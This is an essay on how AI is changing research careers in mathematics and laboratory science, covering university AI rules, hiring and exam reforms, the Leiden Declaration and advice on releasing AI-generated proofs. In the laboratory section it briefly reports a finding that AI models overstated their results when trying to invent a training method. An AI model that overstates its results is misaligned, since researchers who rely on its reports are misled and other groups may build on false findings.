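Chess survived the arrival of stronger machines because its customers wanted a contest between people rather than the best possible moves. There are far more grandmasters today than in 1997, but the title is for life, and many of those who earn a living from chess do it by teaching. Mathematics has some similar customers, including students, readers of popular books and people who enjoy competitions, but its research has never attracted spectators the way chess has.

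Photography created many more jobs in the portrait trade than it destroyed, at least at first. Britain's census counted about 50 photographers in 1851 and more than 2,500 in 1861. Miniature painters could do well if they learned to use a camera, but were in trouble otherwise. The new jobs existed because photographs were cheap enough for millions of people to buy, and someone still had to take each one. Many more people might buy theorems too if AI made them cheap, but AI doesn't need a mathematician present for each one.

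The most worrying comparison is with human computers, the people who did calculations by hand. During the Second World War, the US Army employed scores of women to calculate the paths of shells, and chose six of them to program ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Those six helped invent programming as a profession, which eventually employed millions of people, most of whom had never been human computers. The army had employed the women because it needed the results, so once a machine could produce them, it had no reason to pay anyone to do the arithmetic.

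Scientists who used the numbers did much better. Janna Levin, one of the hosts of Quanta's panel, recalled earlier fears that supercomputers would replace physicists. They didn't, because physicists were paid to explain, and a string of numbers isn't an explanation. Whether mathematicians resemble the human computers or the physicists therefore depends on what the people paying them thought they were buying. A company that wanted a proof that its algorithm works was buying something like a number, while a university wanted a person who understands algebra and can teach it. Most research grants paid for some of each, and nobody had to say how much until the two could be bought separately.

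### How the case differs for laboratory scientists

Paying laboratory scientists is easier to justify because somebody still has to handle the animals, cells and instruments. This reason applies even if a funder doesn't value human understanding. But it lasts only until robots can do this work, and it supports paying technicians as much as scientists.

The people who pay for laboratory science also want different things. In the United States, the health department funds more university research than any other federal agency, and it wants treatments. A drug can help patients even if nobody knows how it works, and doctors have long prescribed some such drugs. The argument that results are worthless until people understand them is therefore much weaker in medicine than in number theory. Goh's example of the doctor also applies here. A mathematician can turn down AI without harming anyone, but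 a cancer researcher who turned down a faster method to preserve her students' jobs would make patients wait longer for treatments.

The need to check results is a stronger reason to employ people in laboratories than in mathematics, because no program like Lean can confirm that an experiment was sound. Epoch AI found that models overstated their results when they tried to invent a training method. An overstated result in biology could mislead other groups for years, or reach a clinical trial. Somebody has to notice when samples were contaminated or an effect is too good to be true, and DeBardeleben argues that people learn to notice such things by doing experiments. A funder that wants reliable results therefore has a practical reason to keep training people who can question them.

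The fire department comparison also fits laboratory science better than mathematics. In 2020, governments needed large numbers of people who already knew how to grow a virus, run a test and organise a trial, and there was no time to train them. A government can use that experience to estimate how many such people it needs, which it can't do for algebraic geometers.

Laboratory scientists have less secure funding, because a group that depends on grants has to justify its staff each time it applies, whereas a department needs people to teach its classes. If a funder comes to believe that robots and software can deliver the same treatments with half the people, it can fund fewer people in the next round of grants.

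## What are universities and research communities proposing to change?

Most proposals would have universities judge researchers by what they understand and can explain, because a paper or thesis no longer proves that its author could have done the work. Several universities already have rules on how graduate students may use AI. Most of the more ambitious ideas date from autumn 2026, so nobody knows yet whether they work. The proposals about money are the vaguest.

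### Practice without AI

Koberda wants doctoral students to work in two modes. In "independent mode" they work without AI while they build or demonstrate a skill AI could exercise for them. In "augmented mode" they may use AI heavily in their research. He hopes this will prevent the kind of loss the Turkish pupils suffered when a chatbot gave them the answers.

Manual gates, the steps that an organisation reserves for people, would serve the same purpose in a workplace. DeBardeleben credits the idea to Richard Mitchell, who took it from aviation and nuclear control. A gate slows every run, and the benefit comes years later, perhaps in another laboratory, so a group with a three-year grant has little reason to add one unless its institution requires it.

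Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, proposes keeping AI out of the timed written exams that American students take before starting a thesis, and giving 20 to 30% of each exam to questions that test judgement. In one sample question, a student claims that if a sequence of functions converges at every point, and the areas under them converge too, then the functions converge uniformly, meaning at the same pace everywhere. A good answer might disprove this with x, x², x³ and so on, between 0 and 1. At every point below 1 the values shrink to 0, and so do the areas, which are 1/(n + 1) for xⁿ. But however large n is, xⁿ is still close to 1 at points just below 1, so the convergence isn't uniform.

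The evidence for using such questions is indirect. Glickenstein cites a study in which professors reading unfamiliar mathematics checked their own understanding and constructed examples more often than students did. The study suggests experts have these habits, but it doesn't show that testing students on them produces experts. He also notes that researchers know little about which qualifying exams work.

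Etingof and Gerovitch propose the largest change to the thesis. They would accept one that proves no result for the first time, if its ideas, questions or connections are original. Supervisors could then keep giving students beginner problems to write about, even ones like Nathanson's, which ChatGPT answered in 17 minutes. Koberda would normally still require a substantial mathematical contribution, along with an account of where the problem came from, which approaches failed and what the student delegated to machines. At the defence, examiners might change a hypothesis and ask what no longer holds, or have the student rebuild part of the argument.

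Koberda warns that nervousness, language and disability all affect how people perform in oral exams, so he would not rely on the defence alone.

There is less agreement on whether universities should teach students to use AI. Etingof and Gerovitch propose small laboratories in which students discuss a problem and take notes, and the professor then asks AI to respond to the notes. Different students check different parts of the response. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026) reports that a summer research programme for undergraduates in Duluth, Minnesota, plans to add a weekly workshop on AI skills in 2027. But Kontorovich, in a conversation published as *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), opposes using doctoral courses to teach prompting. He thinks students will pick it up anyway and should spend the time learning deep mathematics.

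### Rules already in force

Glickenstein's survey of policies shows what universities have actually adopted.

| University | Rule for graduate students |
|---|---|
| Notre Dame (mathematics) | No AI-generated content in comprehensive exams, theses or dissertations without approval |
| Oxford (mathematics) | AI may help with literature searches, code and grammar, but may not write substantial text or interpret results |
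| Northwestern (mathematics) | AI may aid understanding, but students write and check their own homework |
| Georgia | No AI in a thesis unless the student's committee authorises it |
| Auburn | Students disclose AI use and get their committee's approval |
| Illinois State | Students disclose all AI use to their committee |
| Arizona State | Each student's committee decides |

Most of these rules depend on students obeying them. Far more of the 2026 dissertations appeared to contain AI writing than disclosed it, though some of the students' universities may not have required disclosure, so the gap doesn't measure rule-breaking. Glickenstein argues that universities need to change their assessments as well as their rules, and he advises against relying on AI detectors. Doctoral programmes that hold a defence already have one assessment that doesn't depend on disclosure or detectors.

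### Hiring by conversation

Because it is now harder to judge researchers by their publication records, Etingof and Gerovitch propose that hiring committees give more weight to talks, interviews and long mathematical conversations, and expect recommendation letters to come from people who know the candidate well. They would value a theorem equally whether or not its author had heavy help from AI.

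Interviewing every applicant would take a lot of time. If 300 people apply for a post and two professors interview each for an hour, the department spends 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. Interviewing a shortlist of 20 takes only 40 hours, but the department would probably still use papers and letters to draw up the shortlist. Koberda also worries that if judgement replaces counting theorems, a few famous mathematicians could decide who has good taste. He suggests using several evaluators and publishing the standards where possible. He and Kontorovich admit that they have no good way to stop interviewers rewarding confidence or a native speaker's fluency.

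In October, Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. The resulting Harvard CMSA *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit for explaining proofs, posing questions, maintaining shared software and formalising results. It also suggests that they let applicants leave future plans out of their research statements for now. That would help young mathematicians who fear that someone with an AI system will take their unsolved problems.

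The proposals differ most over work that AI could have done. Suppose a postdoc spends six months proving a lemma by hand and a standard AI system can prove it in an hour. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give her no credit for the lemma, only for contributions such as choosing the problem or creating a concept. Harvard CMSA would value the expertise she gained, even though AI's work overlaps with hers. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge her understanding rather than the lemma.

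Guo's rule is hardest on beginners, because AI can most easily reproduce the kind of work they start with. It also becomes stricter as AI improves, so a paper that earned credit in 2026 might earn none when its author applies for a permanent post in 2030, unless the committee judges it by what AI could do in 2026.

Harvard CMSA has urged departments to start acting on these recommendations now, but it is too early to tell whether they have changed who gets hired. Other groups are still consulting. The introduction to Braverman's guest post invites theoretical computer scientists to fill in a survey on how FOCS, one of their two main conferences, should change. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) is a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, written for discussion on 4 December. Its main principle is that people must remain responsible for understanding results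 and judging their value.

### The Leiden Declaration

Thousands of mathematicians have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, according to Monash Lens. It starts from values its supporters want to preserve, including that a proof should explain why something is true and that results belong to particular authors who take credit for them. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists eleven recommendations for individual researchers, including disclosing the tools they use, attributing ideas properly, taking responsibility for correctness, helping with reviewing and welcoming newcomers.

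The declaration also raises the concern that private companies could come to dominate mathematical research and favour results that suit automated methods. Ochigame, a co-author of the declaration, told Gizmodo in *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that regulating the AI industry should be a priority because it affects much more than mathematics. He also suggested that disclosure may be the easiest recommendation to put into practice.

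Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, supports much of the declaration but thinks its recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He agrees that attribution matters, because a mathematician who spends years on a theorem gets little for it except the reputation, grants and promotions that come from being credited by others. Etingof and Gerovitch think this system of ownership can't last. If they are right, careful attribution will still be fair to the people whose ideas AI uses, but it won't be enough to sustain careers.

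Sloman (2026) reported on the declaration in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* on 2 June, three months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Rules on disclosure and responsibility work well for a mathematician who uses AI in her own paper, but they are harder to apply when a company releases hundreds of proofs that nobody understands.

### Advice to AI companies

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) deals with that second situation. Its nine members include Gowers, Vakil and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union who endorsed the Leiden Declaration. OpenAI had approached some of them about joining an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead, with OpenAI's agreement. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality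 requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support.

On 21 September, in OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. AGMAI asked mathematicians how it should release them and received over 600 replies. Its advice came eight days later, in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If they continue, it wants them to do the following for any proof that nobody yet understands:

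- search the literature and cite earlier ideas, even if the model found them independently
- produce a readable version, and a formal proof where possible
- deposit the result in a repository that no AI company controls
- publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost
- report how the problems were chosen, and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve
- help pay for people to understand the result

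OpenAI followed some of this advice when it released its 722 manuscripts a week later. It reported the number of problems it had posed, about 4,000, and how long an average result took, and many of the proofs had formal versions. But the manuscripts came from an unreleased model, and the experts who examined its Yang–Mills proof later found that it gave inadequate credit. AGMAI has no power to enforce its recommendations. AGMAI could also have asked for a list of the problems the model failed to solve, which would help students more than the number of problems posed.

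### Who would pay?

Harvard CMSA wants universities and funding agencies to prioritize training and funding students and early-career mathematicians. It also proposes internships, joint appointments and leave policies that make it easier to move between universities and industry. These measures could give young mathematicians more choices at fairly low cost, but they wouldn't necessarily create more academic posts.

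The most direct way to protect junior posts would be to pay for more fellowships, which support students whether or not a group needs their labour. In the earlier example, cheap AI meant that a laboratory student cost her group $33,000 a year more than her work was worth to it. American universities have about 62,000 doctoral students in biology. If 40% of them live on research assistantships, as recent graduates did, covering that gap for those students would cost about $820 million a year. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because it uses an invented budget and assumes AI does all the routine work.

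AI companies could afford to help. At a Dartmouth professor's estimate of $500,000 per doctorate, the $15 million that OpenAI probably spent on computing for its Navier–Stokes proof would train 30 mathematicians. AGMAI wants existing nonprofits to distribute such money, so that companies don't decide what people study, and wants the amount to depend on the importance and complexity of the results. The money would pay people to explain AI's proofs, which many young mathematicians don't want to do full-time. Fellowships that don't require this work would suit them better, but companies have less reason to offer them.

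Reforms that seem free also cost money, because they take up professors' time. If each of 30 professors in a department spent 50 more hours a year on oral exams, interviews and mentoring, that would add up to 1,500 hours, nearly a full-time post. Harvard CMSA accepts that its changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. Departments would take on this work while universities such as Dartmouth, which has paused doctoral admissions in mathematics, look for savings.

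### The geoscientists' letter

Young scientists outside mathematics have reached similar conclusions. In November 2026, 36 geoscientists, most of them early in their careers, published an open letter called *The Human Guarantee* (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). The guarantee is that people critically check scientific claims and take responsibility for them, whether or not AI helped produce them. The geoscientists welcome AI for coding, translation and data analysis, but worry that institutions will use it to replace the work that trains young researchers.

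Their examples show why checking is harder in geoscience than in mathematics. Seismologists use AI to detect the arrival of earthquake waves in recordings. A researcher who assumes the software works may miss arrivals or accept false ones, especially in conditions unlike those in its training data. Zaccagnino and colleagues recommend inspecting some recordings by hand, including those where the software found nothing. A laboratory could make this inspection a manual gate, since a student who does it helps protect the results and learns what a real signal looks like.

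They recommend oral discussion in examinations and academic appointments, with alternatives for people it doesn't suit. They also want institutions to allow time for peer review, reward good mentoring and provide stable funding for observations and training. Stable funding matters more to them than to mathematicians, because a gap can interrupt measurements that nobody can repeat.

### Who should enter the field?

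Even if departments adopted all these reforms, some students might not want the resulting jobs. In *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (Anonymous, 2026), a doctoral student says they plan to leave academia after graduating. The student loves spending weeks on a lemma, failing, and slowly seeing why the solution has to take the form it does, and gives neither job security nor AI's superior ability as the reason for leaving. Terence Tao's proposal for "Math 2.0" would shift the profession's emphasis from solving problems towards explaining results, developing frameworks and organising what is known. The student thinks this work is valuable but may not attract people who came to mathematics to discover things for themselves.

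Anonymous also asks how newcomers would acquire the judgement that such work needs, since established mathematicians developed theirs by struggling with hard problems. One answer would be to keep independent problem-solving in graduate training, which is roughly what Etingof and Gerovitch expect. Anonymous doubts that this is enough, because students would have to spend years mastering something that is no longer their profession's main work.

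Álvaro Lozano-Robledo had called it "paradoxical" that people would not want to join a field during a scientific revolution. In his reply on Proofs and Prompts, he agrees that AI threatens the way mathematicians work, and he calls the companies' race to build better mathematical models a publicity stunt. But he thinks trying to preserve the old ways only delays the inevitable. He argues that nobody is in charge of mathematics and that Tao doesn't speak for everyone, so students who dislike the field's direction should stay and help change it.

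This is a good answer to the fear that senior mathematicians have already decided the future of mathematics. It is less convincing as career advice, because a student without a permanent post has little influence over departments and none over AI companies. It also leaves open whether people who enjoy explaining mathematics, but not the long struggle to prove it, could become good judges of it. If they couldn't, mathematics would need to keep attracting people like Anonymous.

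### Refusing AI

Some mathematicians want a place for work done entirely without AI. *Math after AI* describes Weinreich's proposal that universities give extra weight to AI-free papers when considering people for permanent posts. Barak objects that anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics can't ignore discoveries made with AI. He also says it is unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite results that relied on AI.

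The rule would also be hard to enforce. Koberda notes that readers generally can't tell from a finished paper how its author produced it. A reward for AI-free work would therefore go partly to people who lied about using AI, at the expense of those who were honest.

Harvard CMSA more mildly recommends that mathematicians maintain ways to contribute that don't depend on AI. Etingof and Gerovitch also respect the choice of people who refuse to use AI, whom they call "AI-vegan". Hiring by conversation would probably help such people more than a special category of papers would, because a candidate who never uses AI can still show at a blackboard how much mathematics she understands.
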